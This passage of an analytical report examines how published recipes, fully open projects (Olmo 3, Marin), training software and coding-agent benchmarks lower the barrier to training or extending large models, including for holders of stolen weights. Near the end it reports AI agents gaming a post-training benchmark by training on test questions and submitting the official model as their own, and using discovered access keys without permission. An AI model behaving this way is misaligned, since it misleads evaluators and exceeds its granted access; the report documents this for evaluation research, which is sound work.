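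Keller Jordan and collaborators developed Muon in the open on small models and published it in 2024. Researchers at Moonshot then showed how to use it on large models in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). They added weight decay and rescaled the updates so that teams could reuse their AdamW learning rates. DeepSeek adopted both changes for V4 and altered Muon's polynomial. It left out Moonshot's technique for stopping attention scores from growing without limit, because V4's attention already normalises its inputs. By November 2026, InfiX AI was also using Muon.

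Copying Muon's formula was easier than adapting the training software to it. Muon needs whole matrices, while the usual memory-saving software cuts each matrix into pieces and spreads them over many chips. DeepSeek assigns whole matrices to chips with a packing algorithm and fills the gaps with padding, which typically adds less than 10 per cent to memory use. InfiX AI, which designed its software for a cluster of limited size, wrote its own routines for sending uneven pieces and so avoids the padding. The next team may well have to adapt the software again, but it can start from these two published solutions.

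### What the V4 report omits

DeepSeek devotes two paragraphs to the data for a model trained on 33 trillion tokens. It names broad categories (mathematics, code, web pages, long documents) and says it filters out machine-generated and templated pages. In a separate model card, DeepSeek divides its main pretraining data into public and licensed data. This is too little detail for anyone to assemble a similar collection.

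The table sorts the main omissions by kind of know-how. The sorting is partly a guess, since only DeepSeek knows what its staff have written down.

| What a copier needs | What DeepSeek published | Kind of know-how missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions of the data mixture | Broad categories and a total | Withheld |
| Filtering rules | One or two examples | Withheld |
| Small-scale experiments | Mostly conclusions, without the trials behind them | Withheld where records exist, otherwise unwritten |
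| Failed runs and abandoned designs | Jumps in the loss, without their number or cost | Partly withheld, probably much of it unwritten |
| Training code | Some kernels and the code for running the model | Withheld |
| Exact triggers and durations | Phrases such as "a certain period" | Withheld |
| Daily operation of the cluster | Almost nothing about pretraining | Logs withheld; judgement practised |

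A copier would need time to work out the missing triggers and durations, even though they look minor. DeepSeek gives no value for Δt, the age of the weights in Anticipatory Routing. It trained Flash with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens, but discloses only that this stage was longer for Pro. It describes the starting batch size only as "a small size". An outsider would have to find each of these values by experiment, though each is presumably one line in a configuration file at DeepSeek.

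DeepSeek's V4 report refers readers to the V3 report for everything it does not specify, and to a separate paper for the engineering behind the four mixed vectors. The V3 report gave the number of chips (2,048), the total chip-hours (about 2.8 million) and the results of small trials of two of its main techniques. The V4 report includes none of these. This is a modest sign that the barrier of withheld know-how is growing, but it may have more to do with the politics of chips, since DeepSeek is promoting Huawei's hardware and, according to ChinaTalk, trained V4 on Nvidia's. Other Chinese laboratories have gone further and begun to close their best models.

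Other detailed reports have similar gaps. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 fully explains its main remedy for training instability but sorts its 15.5 trillion tokens of training data under four headings: web text, code, mathematics and knowledge. *InfiX-V1* describes filtering in much more detail. InfiX AI sorts web pages by subject and purpose, applies different rules to each category, and then uses trained classifiers to remove the remaining low-quality material. It writes a separate program for each of the best websites to extract text, tables and formulas. It also removes exact copies, near-copies and passages with the same meaning. A competent team could imitate the procedure but would have to work out the thresholds and proportions for itself.

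InfiX AI also published some of its small-scale experiments, and they show what readers of the V4 report are missing. The company trains a small model and enlarges it several times during the run. To test whether adding layers partway through saves compute, it fitted curves to the loss L that models reached with compute C:

- full depth from the start: L = 2.426 × C^(−0.0597)
- layers added partway: L = 2.394 × C^(−0.0597)

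The second method reaches the same loss with about 20 per cent less compute, since (2.394/2.426)^(1/0.0597) ≈ 0.80. A reader can check that figure, see how small the difference in loss is, and judge whether to trust the saving at a larger scale. Readers of the V4 report can't check most of DeepSeek's choices this way.

### Whether a report is enough

No independent team is known to have rebuilt V4, though some group with enough chips should have done so by now if reports like this one were sufficient. The nearest case is InfiX-V1, which appeared about seven months after V4.

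InfiX AI tested its base model, InfiX-V1, before post-training, against the base versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro on 23 benchmarks. InfiX-V1 averaged 80.6, compared with 79.3 for Flash and 80.9 for Pro, after training on 13.4 trillion tokens, less than half as many as either. The match with Flash is plausible, but the match with Pro is doubtful because the benchmarks omit the two tests of factual recall on which Pro did far better than Flash in DeepSeek's own evaluation (62.6 against 33.9 on one, 55.2 against 30.1 on the other). Test conditions also affect scores a great deal. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, DeepSeek measured 53.9 for Pro and InfiX AI measured 44.1, a difference of almost ten points for the same model, compared with InfiX-V1's average lead of 1.3 points over Flash.

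InfiX-V1 also differs from V4. It uses Megatron-LM (an open training framework), Muon, and DeepSeek's methods for balancing the load between experts and for storing the specialists' outputs, but not V4's compressed attention, four mixed vectors or Anticipatory Routing. The case therefore shows that a capable team could combine published parts with its own experiments and reach roughly the level of V4-Flash without DeepSeek's data or training code, but it does not show that the V4 report is sufficient. In some ways this is more impressive than a copy, because the team had to judge which parts to use. The team did have some help from existing models, since it used what it calls a strong model to correct errors in its web text.

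All of this concerns the fixed-level barrier. V4-Flash was the smaller of two models in a family that was already months behind the frontier when it came out. In September 2026 DeepSeek released a successor to Flash with 552 billion weights, according to *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (China Economic Review, 2026). Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a new overall architecture, a second version of the compressed attention and a different way of updating some of the weights. Anyone who began copying V4 in April would have been following an outdated recipe within five months.

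Even a group that starts from V4's published weights has engineering problems to solve. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) reports an attempt to train V4-Pro further on problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The baseline set-up ran out of memory. Freezing the router made training possible, and the researchers then developed a leaner method that trained the router too. A thief with stolen weights and a modest cluster would probably also run out of memory, but the paper now describes one way around the problem.

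### Who benefits

People who worry about open recipes are often told that the recipes mainly help those who are already expert. The V4 report supports this. DeepSeek gives only one sentence to a change in the schedule that keeps a long chain of chips busy, and that sentence is useful only to someone who has run such a schedule. InfiX AI could use published methods because it could also run scaling experiments, write its own communication software and diagnose rounding errors in a router. A group without those skills would not know which of V4's many settings to change when its own run went wrong. Hugging Face's playbook was written to teach, and it probably helps beginners more than the V4 report does.

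But the reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because a group able to steal a frontier model's weights is unlikely to consist of beginners, and a state could assign experienced engineers to the job. For such people, a report removes months of searching by showing which of many plausible ideas worked in a training run of 33 trillion tokens. It also narrows what they still need to learn to the data and practical judgement that DeepSeek left out.

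The judgement that DeepSeek's V4 report omits stays with the company's staff. The report lists nearly 300 research and engineering authors and marks ten of them as having left, as TechNode's *deepseek v4 report shows multiple rd staff departures* (2026) noted. According to ChinaTalk, core contributors have gone to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, among others. Those companies could read the report like everyone else, but they also employ people who can explain what it leaves out.

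## Fully open training projects and open training software

A fully open project publishes most of what DeepSeek left out of its V4 report: the training data, the code for every stage, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Few groups do this. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their data and code as well as their weights. His examples are EleutherAI, Hugging Face, the research institute Ai2 and a project called Marin. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall a little short because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their training data.

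### What Ai2 released with Olmo 3

Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, and readers can download the materials it describes. The release includes the 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix, in the proportions the team used, and the pool of about 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which the team drew the mix. It also includes the 100 billion tokens for midtraining, a short stage of higher-quality material that follows the main run, and the long documents for the stage after that. Ai2 also published its programs for removing duplicates and test questions, its training code, every intermediate checkpoint and the logs. Groups with little compute can use sample mixes of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens.

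This supplies every item marked simply as withheld in the table of V4's omissions. The data may be the most valuable part. Olmo 3 has nearly the same architecture and settings as its predecessor, Olmo 2, but the 32-billion-weight base model's score rose from 20.5 to 39.7 on Ai2's coding tests and from 53.9 to 61.9 on its mathematics tests. Most of the gain probably came from better data, since little else changed.

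Ettinger and colleagues also report that training the 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s (an Nvidia accelerator), which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This figure covers only applying a finished recipe, which the team had worked out on models with 7 billion weights or fewer. It excludes the team's experiments and the salaries of the paper's nearly 70 authors.

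By a rough estimate from the published numbers, crashes, restarts and other delays took up about a fifth of the 32B model's pretraining time. At its full speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024 would have covered about 6.9 trillion tokens, but the run covered 5.5 trillion. Reinforcement learning also lost at least one day out of about five.

### How Olmo 3 compares

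The table gives base-model scores from the Olmo 3 paper. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 are open-weight models, and Marin 32B is fully open. Ai2 used the first three sets of tests while developing Olmo 3 and ran the last three on it only after finishing development.

| Tests | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Marin 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 49.3 |
| Coding | 39.7 | 48.3 | 41.6 | 30.8 |
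| Science, multiple choice | 74.5 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 75.9 |
| Held out: DeepMind Math | 29.6 | 40.7 | 35.3 | 26.7 |
| Held out: LBPP (coding) | 21.8 | 40.3 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| Held out: MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 49.7 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 48.1 |

Olmo 3 trails Qwen by less than 3 points on the mathematics tests its developers tracked during development and by 11 on the one they held out. In coding, the gap grows from about 9 points to more than 18. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, and the pattern is mixed against Gemma, but the held-out scores are probably the better guide to how close Ai2 has come to matching these models.

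The reasoning version, Olmo 3.1 Think, did better. Ai2 produced it in December 2025 by continuing reinforcement learning for another 21 days. It scored 78.1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 70.9 for Qwen 3 32B, but was well behind on GPQA's science questions (57.5 against 67.3). Qwen 3 had come out eight months earlier, though its developer trained it on about six times as many tokens. Some of Olmo's post-training data is synthetic examples of long reasoning, so it may have learned partly through distillation.

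These comparisons are all among small models, and the frontier was much further ahead. A fully open project therefore shows an outsider in complete detail how to build a model that trails the best open-weight models of its size by most of a year.

### Reading the log of a run that went wrong

Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, goes further than Ai2 by working in public during its training runs. Anyone can watch the loss curve and comment on it. In 2025 the project trained a 32-billion-parameter model. On most days, one person kept the run going, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

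Marin's 32-billion-parameter model used the same design as Meta's Llama 3, which had worked well for Marin's 8-billion-parameter model. The loss began to spike far more often than it had in the smaller model, but it recovered each time. According to Marin's public log, the team was not too worried because the 32B model was well ahead of the 8B model for the same amount of computation. Some outsiders who followed the log told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. At step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes became impossible to control. Marin's retrospective lists what the team tried.

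| Step | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Limit the gradient (the combined signal for changing the weights) to a fifth of the earlier maximum | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Limit any update much larger than recent ones | Spikes continued, perhaps milder |
| Before 80,000 | Skip such updates altogether, on a tip from a member of the Olmo team | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Rebuild the optimiser's running totals | Calm for a few thousand steps, then spikes |
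| 80,000 | Switch the optimiser to Muon | The loss eventually climbed |
| 80,000 | Add QK-norm | Spikes stopped |

QK-norm is a small change to attention. To decide how much one token should draw on another, the model multiplies two vectors, a query q and a key k, and the result grows with their lengths:

score = |q| |k| cos θ

If the query and key vectors keep getting longer during training, the attention scores can grow uncontrollably. QK-norm rescales both vectors before they are multiplied. The team added it to the damaged model, kept the other weights, and recovered the lost performance within about 10 billion tokens.

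A conventional paper might have covered all this in one sentence, but a newcomer can learn more from the log. Unusually large updates always came before the gradient jumped, and the gradient jumped before the loss did, so an engineer who watches only the loss will notice the problem late. The log also records five plausible remedies that failed, so a reader with similar trouble would know to suspect the attention layers sooner. The team had considered QK-norm at first but decided against it, because the 8B model and a trial at 70B had both been stable without it. Meta seems to have trained much larger models without it too. A recipe that worked for one team can evidently depend on something that team never wrote down, and Marin still does not know what it was in this case.

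But the onlookers all had the same curves and still disagreed about whether to stop the run. A log stops being useful at that point, because the decision takes practised know-how. One of the remedies also reached Marin as a personal tip, much as the Russians' methods reached Glasgow.

The last phase of training brought two more problems. Near step 190,000 the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate validation text did not move at all. That combination pointed to the data, since a damaged model would have done worse on both. Marin's software shuffled N blocks of data by sending position x to

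p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

which is cheap and uses every block exactly once. With a million blocks and a = 3, however, a thousand consecutive positions all come from the same stretch of 3,000 neighbouring blocks, and if the data is stored by source, the model gets a long run of similar text. Marin switched to a formula that mixes more thoroughly.

The other problem was that the model scored about 22 points lower in mathematics than the weakest comparable model. Questions from the test had ended up in the training data in a different format from the one Marin used for testing, and the model did poorly on the original wording. The team discarded the whole phase, more than a trillion tokens of training, and reran it with clean data.

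Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* also records smaller decisions, each with a link to its log and a one-line conclusion. One concerns z-loss, a mild penalty that stops a model's raw output scores from growing. The team concluded that it "seems not harmful", so they kept it. More than a year later, while preparing a much larger model, they found that long training runs became unstable without it.

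Developers who publish only a report seldom disclose as much as fully open projects do. One example is Arcee AI's Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states in its abstract that training finished with zero loss spikes. The summary of a talk on the model, in AI Council's *Model Systems*, repeats this but says the talk will also cover faults in brand-new chips, what broke when the team first ran Muon at scale, and six changes the team made at once when the router started to collapse mid-run. Both descriptions can be true, since a router can fail without the loss jumping. Because the team made all six changes together, it may be hard even for Arcee to tell which ones worked.

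Trinity is also one of the few recent cases of a new team succeeding. In the Interconnects interview *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, Arcee's leaders discuss building a team for training at this level in six months. They partnered with two other companies, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI, on the model.

### What a checkpoint is good for

With a checkpoint, people can make a training decision again themselves instead of only reading about it in a log. For example, a group that wanted to learn how to choose midtraining data would otherwise have to pretrain a model first, which took Ai2 more than six weeks. If the group starts from Olmo's checkpoint at the end of pretraining, it needs only 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the number used in pretraining. Ai2 did two such runs side by side on 512 chips each, merged the results and tested them in about a day and a half. The group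 can then compare its own model with Ai2's.

If people learn training by doing it, as Hugging Face maintains, this makes each lesson much cheaper. They still get little practice at the riskiest part, keeping a long pretraining run going. The lessons also don't transfer directly to stolen weights, because a thief who wants to redo midtraining needs the model's state from before that stage, and stealing only the finished model would not provide it.

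Ai2 has since released a suite of models intended for this kind of study, with checkpoints saved throughout training. *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. They are cheap enough for a university laboratory to work with, but very far from the frontier.

### A much larger open run

On 5 November 2026, Marin finished pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active per token, on 18 trillion tokens. The non-profit Open Athena, which now employs Marin's full-time engineers, described it in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) as the largest open and live training run in history. A foundation belonging to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife paid for the chips, 768 of Nvidia's GB200s. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took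 about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of V4-Pro's total but eight times that of GPT-3, a model that few groups could copy in 2022.

Marin trained its 535B-A23B model with ten full-time staff. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) says the run behaved "almost boringly well" and contrasts it with the training of the 32B model, when the project had one full-time employee. He gives two reasons for the change. The team had learned to predict a large run's loss from small ones, and before training ended it published a forecast for this model based on runs 300 times smaller. It had also built software that restarts the run automatically after a hardware failure, so the on-call engineers did not need pagers. A year earlier, most of the project's know-how had been in Hall's head, but the project hardly slowed down when he missed most of the preparation for this run because of a holiday and then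 illness.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains that the preparation still took a great deal of judgement. Dial, who led the model's design, had the chips from mid-July and a deadline in December. Every week the team had to decide whether to launch or spend another week making the software faster. With about 80 days of training ahead, another week of tuning was worthwhile only if it made training about 10 per cent faster (80/73 ≈ 1.10), and nobody could know the gain beforehand. The team also stayed close to the design of two earlier models that had trained without a single spike, because a cleverer architecture would have had to be good enough to justify giving up that evidence.

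Dial worried most about problems nobody had thought of. In the month before launch, he used the chips as heavily as possible and looked through large numbers of plots by hand, without knowing what he was looking for. He describes one bug that occurred about once in 10,000 steps, in one run out of ten. A calculation shared between chips occasionally came out wrong and made the size of the output layer's weights collapse. A team that ran only a few short trials would very likely have missed the bug until the middle of the real run.

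The team also found a problem with a setting that looked fine by raising the learning rate. With a particular treatment of the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the largest jump in the embedding's gradient was about 6 times the typical size. At a learning rate 1.2 times higher it was about 60 times, and at 1.4 times higher about 700. The original setting worked but was close to becoming unstable, so the team changed the treatment. Anyone can now copy this test, which takes a few small runs.

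Preparing the data took similar effort, and others can reuse that work too. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team started with 152 open datasets, sorted what remained after cleaning into 200 groups by topic and quality, and trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures. The team then used a regression on the models' scores to set the proportions for the large run. Marin has published the small runs as a dataset, so other groups can build on the results without repeating the experiments. However, most of the 25 trillion tokens came from a handful of open laboratories. Open projects depend on one another's data, and the supply could dry up if a few of them stopped.

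The 535B run is strong evidence that the barrier to reaching a fixed level of capability has fallen for a small expert team with donated chips. It is little evidence about the moving frontier, and it does not show that ten people can now train a frontier model. The best evidence on Marin's distance from other developers concerns Snowball, a smaller model with 67 billion weights. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size and about level with gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

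### Splitting a model across 1,024 chips

Much of what these teams know is in their software. A training framework is a program that spreads a model over many chips and keeps them working together. In *Levanter*, Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) named Nvidia's Megatron-LM as the best-known open framework, and EleutherAI had built its own from it. TorchTitan, from the developers of the PyTorch library, does a similar job. Marin trained its early models with Levanter, which gives exactly the same result each time it runs the same configuration, even if the run stops and resumes. This lets engineers reproduce bugs, and newcomers who install Levanter get the benefit without ever having had to track down a bug they couldn't reproduce.

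Training a model of Olmo's size, 32 billion weights, on 1,024 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each shows how much a framework does. In a common set-up, each weight needs 16 bytes during training: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for a more precise copy and the optimiser's running totals. The total is 512 gigabytes, which requires at least seven chips before the model processes any tokens.

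One plan is to give each chip a 1,024th of everything, or half a gigabyte. Before computing a layer, a chip collects that layer's weights from the other chips, and it discards them afterwards. Olmo's batches of 8 million tokens contain about 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so each chip works on one sequence. In every step, each chip has to receive the full 64 gigabytes of weights twice, once to make predictions and once to compute the gradients, and then exchange a similar volume of gradients. At Olmo's speed a step lasts about 4.2 seconds, so each chip has to transfer some 190 gigabytes in that time without delaying its computation. The framework manages this by fetching the next layer's weights while the chip is still computing the current layer.

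Another plan cuts up the model itself. Eight chips share each matrix, four such groups hold a quarter of the layers each, and the cluster runs 32 copies of the arrangement (8 × 4 × 32 = 1,024). Each chip now stores 16 gigabytes and moves far fewer weights. But the second group can't start until the first has finished with a piece of text, and at the end of the step the groups fall idle one after another. With p groups in a chain and m pieces of text per copy, the idle share of the time in a simple schedule is

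(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Each copy gets 32 of the 1,024 sequences. If it processes them one at a time, the chips are idle for 3/35 of the time, or about 9 per cent. Processing them in pairs makes better use of each chip's arithmetic capacity but raises the idle share to 3/19, or about 16 per cent.

Given a few settings, a modern framework carries out either plan. It cuts the matrices, inserts the transfers and saves checkpoints. The engineer chooses the plan, and there are 66 ways to divide 1,024 chips among these three kinds of splitting. Some are easy to rule out. For example, the eight chips that share a matrix should sit in the same server, because links are much faster within a server than between servers. A poor choice usually slows the run without making it wrong, and an engineer can detect it with a test of a few minutes. So a patient newcomer, or a program, could find a decent plan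 by trial and error.

Other decisions are harder to test. Under the first plan, a group using 2,048 chips would not have enough sequences for all of them. It could double the batch, which may change how well the model learns, or split each sequence across chips, which adds communication between them. Speed measurements alone can't show which is better, so someone has to train models both ways or know the results from an earlier run.

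Code quality matters a great deal even when the plan is right. On the 32B model, Ai2's pretraining software reached 41 per cent model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into training. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that one stage of post-training ran eight times as fast after Ai2 moved it from its flexible research code to this software. An outsider who downloads the faster software gets that speedup without having to do the engineering.

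### Software for reinforcement learning

Open software is weaker in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write answers as well as learn from them. Answers vary greatly in length, and in a simple system most of the chips sit idle until the longest one is finished. Ai2 published its improvements with a measurement for each, starting from 881 tokens a second. Starting a new answer as soon as any old one finished raised this to 975, and better coordination between parts of the program raised it to 1,358. Updating the model's weights while answers were still in progress raised it to 2,949. Even then, the system used only about 1 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, because the speed of writing text one token at a time depends mostly on how fast the chips can read their memory.

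Feuer considers open reinforcement-learning frameworks immature compared with those of frontier labs, and says there is very little good public data for this stage. Marin started from two open packages, SkyRL and Harbor, but still had to build its own system around them. Feuer compares pretraining to a marathon and post-training to a hedge maze. The team produced more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, most of which got worse on at least some tests. The released model descends from 14 of them through a combination of four techniques, and Marin has published the whole family tree, including the unsuccessful branches. Good public software is scarcest for post-training, where it would help outsiders most because recent frontier gains have come increasingly from this stage.

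### Limits of scale, and V4's first day

Fully open projects have also documented training only on fairly small clusters, so their software doesn't include what laboratories learn from running larger ones. Olmo 3 used up to 1,024 chips, and Marin's largest run used 768. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200s, according to *mai 1*, a set of online notes on the model. Other laboratories use far larger clusters, where operators still write their own communication layers, the software that moves data between chips. Meta built one for clusters of more than 100,000 chips. Even DeepSeek and InfiX AI, which work on a smaller scale, had to write some of these routines themselves.

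People who think the barrier is falling quickly can cite the release of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. Two open packages supported the model that same day: SGLang, which runs models for users, and Miles, which trains them further with reinforcement learning. Supporting a design as unusual as V4's took serious work that developers can hardly have done in a day, so they presumably had the details in advance. Still, any other group that wanted to run V4 or continue its post-training could immediately start from working code instead of having to decipher DeepSeek's report.

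That pace is impressive, and it applies to exactly the tasks that matter to someone who holds weights and wants to build on them. It doesn't extend to pretraining a new V4, because DeepSeek kept most of that code private. The speed also depended on DeepSeek, which wanted its model used and so had good reason to publish the design and help others support it. Nobody will publish day-one support for a stolen closed model. If its architecture is as unusual as V4's, the thief's engineers will have to adapt SGLang and Miles themselves, working from the names and shapes of the tensors.

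## Tests of AI agents on training work

Adapting open software to an unfamiliar model is mostly programming, which AI now does well. If coding agents can do the engineering that published recipes leave out, a group with stolen weights needs fewer experienced people. Researchers have tested agents on several kinds of training work since 2025, mostly at small scale.

### Training engines written from scratch

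The largest thing agents have built in these tests is a training engine, the program that carries out every step of training. In September 2026, He, Zhu and colleagues (*ForgeTrain*) gave agents an empty repository and had them write engines for seven combinations of model and chip. All seven achieved higher chip utilisation (MFU) than the established software they replaced, with relative gains of 4.7 to 33.2 per cent.

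Megatron-LM can be improved on because it has to support every model and chip. Its main directory has about 128,000 lines of code, and roughly one in 134 is a branch that depends on a configuration setting. Some settings conflict. Megatron-LM can overlap two kinds of communication with computation, but one kind requires a certain setting to equal 1 and the other requires it to be higher, so a mixture-of-experts model that uses both kinds can overlap only one. An engine written for a single model avoids such conflicts, but writing a new one for each model was seldom worth the effort until agents made code easier to produce.

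The agent begins by running a trusted framework on the target model and recording its intermediate values, including the outputs of each layer, the gradients and the optimiser's running totals. For a model with 0.5 billion weights, it recorded 522 tensors. It then works on its own engine until every recorded tensor a and its counterpart b satisfy

max |a − b| = 0

Requiring bit-for-bit agreement rules out even rounding differences, which are usually harmless, but it gives the agent hundreds of exact checks and lets it locate an error from a single wrong bit. A matching loss curve would be weaker evidence that the engine trains correctly, because errors can cancel out or take thousands of steps to show. On eight chips, an exact copy ran at about 80 per cent of Megatron-LM's speed.

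In the next stage the agent may merge and reorder operations, which changes the rounding. The loss now has to stay within the normal variation between runs. Every change must pass a gate, which is a real training run that measures quality and speed. The software undoes any change that fails. The agent cannot edit the gates, and a second agent checks for faked measurements.

| Model | Chips | Reference MFU (%) | Agent's MFU (%) | Relative gain |
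|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2 H100 | 42.4 | 46.2 | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM4 0.5B | 2 H100 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 4.9% |
| MiniCPM5 1B | 2 H100 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 4.7% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 8 H100 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 5.2% |
| MiniCPM5 16B (mixture-of-experts) | 8 H100 | 23.5 | 27.6 | 17.7% |
| MiniCPM5 1B | 2 Ascend 910 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 15.5% |
| MiniCPM5 130M | 2 Ascend 910 | 23.0 | 30.6 | 33.2% |

The agents' gains were largest where the reference was probably weakest. For ordinary models on Nvidia's chips, they gained 5 to 9 per cent over Megatron-LM, which engineers have spent years tuning for that use. On Huawei's Ascend chips, the reference for the 1B model was MindSpeed, Huawei's own framework. For the smallest model, according to the paper's description of the set-up, the reference was plain PyTorch, a general library that is easier to beat.

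ForgeTrain needs a correct reference to copy. If plain PyTorch is enough, a competent engineer can write a slow but correct reference for most known designs. For a stolen model of unknown design, the engineer could check the reference only by seeing whether the weights produce sensible text. A reference also specifies only how the computation runs, so the data, the learning rate and the remedies for instability have to come from somewhere else.

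The agents also relied on a written corpus of optimisation experience. The gates reward immediate improvement, so an unaided agent stops once every small change makes performance worse. For example, a kernel for the backward pass of attention started at 5.19 milliseconds, slowed to between 6.3 and 6.9 while the agent rebuilt its structure, dropped to 2.22 after a change in how it stored data, and finished at 1.90. A leading hand-written version took 2.01. The corpus records which temporary slowdowns have led to later gains, which is practical know-how that someone has written down. He and colleagues did not run the system with only the corpus removed, so its contribution to the gain is unknown.

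They did test two reduced versions of the system. In the first, an agent with none of the surrounding structure sped up training by cutting the optimiser's precision from 32 bits to 16, with no check that the model still learned as well. In the second, the agent had the intermediate targets but no quality standard for judging when exact agreement was no longer necessary. It kept requiring exact agreement and stayed near 37 per cent MFU for 33 rounds, while the full system reached 46.1 per cent on the same model.

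The long training runs covered only models with 130 million to 1 billion weights. In all three comparisons, the models trained with the engines had average test scores within a point of the reference. The 1B model finished a 48,000-step stage with a loss of 1.3227, against 1.3226 with MindSpeed. The speed advantage was smaller than in the short tests, about 3 per cent for the 0.5B model on 16 H100s and 10 per cent for the 1B model on 32 Ascend chips. An older AI model wrote the engine for the 0.5B model, so the number of chips may not explain its smaller speed advantage. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the method working on larger models.

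ForgeTrain mainly tests unwritten know-how, the many small decisions that turn known techniques into fast code for a particular machine. Agents now appear to be very good at this. The agent that built the 0.5B engine for the long run rediscovered Megatron-LM's standard optimisations in its first nine steps and overtook Megatron-LM after about ten hours.

### Post-training a small model in ten hours

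Writing an engine has a right answer, but post-training requires choices about data and method that no reference settles. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave each agent a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, one H100, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a single test. The agents got no starter code or training data. With four base models and seven tests, each agent faced 28 tasks. The overall score weights each test i by

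w_i ∝ 1 / (official_i − base_i)

where the two terms are the scores of the developer's own post-trained model and of the untouched base model. Tests on which even the developers gained little therefore count for more.

The best agent in the first version, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the official models. The scores on individual tests are more informative, especially when compared with those of a base model given a few worked examples in its prompt and no training.

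| Test | Base model | Base model with examples | Claude Opus 4.6's models | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Science questions | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
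| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |

On every test except function calling, ten hours of training by an agent achieved roughly what a few examples in the prompt would have. The agents had mostly taught the models how to present an answer. Function calling means writing a correctly formatted request to another program, so it depends almost entirely on format, and agents sometimes beat the models' developers at it. One agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent, against 67 per cent for Google's own version, though Google was building a general assistant and the agent was training for a single test.

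The agents did not lack a written recipe, since they could search the web and Hugging Face has documented at length how it post-trained SmolLM3, one of the base models. Ten hours on one chip is far less than a developer uses, which explains part of the shortfall, but some agents also used the time badly. In one published log, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on about 203,000 examples without first working out how long that would take. An engineer who had made that mistake before would have timed a few steps first. The run timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38 per cent complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and eventually raised the model's coding score from 0 to 37 per cent.

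Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the official post-trained model and submitting it as their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect cheating and gave the agents it caught the base model's score. A group without such checks could easily believe that an agent had improved its model when the agent had only trained it on the test questions.

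Scores have risen quickly. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* puts the best agent at 27.9. By June 2026, *ANDES* (2026), a system that diagnoses a model's errors and creates training data to address them, had reached 33.4, against 28.6 for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. ANDES achieved about 59 per cent of the developers' improvement over the base models, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 6 per cent for a Claude model released in September 2025. Agents built on late-2026 models would probably do better.

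Written experience also helps agents with training work. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that agents working from a bare command line made errors such as misformatting conversations or packing training sequences incorrectly. The team turned the habits of human engineers into explicit procedures. An agent has to inspect the test's real format before preparing data, do a small trial before a full run, read 15 random answers after each evaluation, and log every attempt. These procedures raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6. That put the DeepSeek model about level with GPT-5.4 working without the procedures in the same agent software (19.7).

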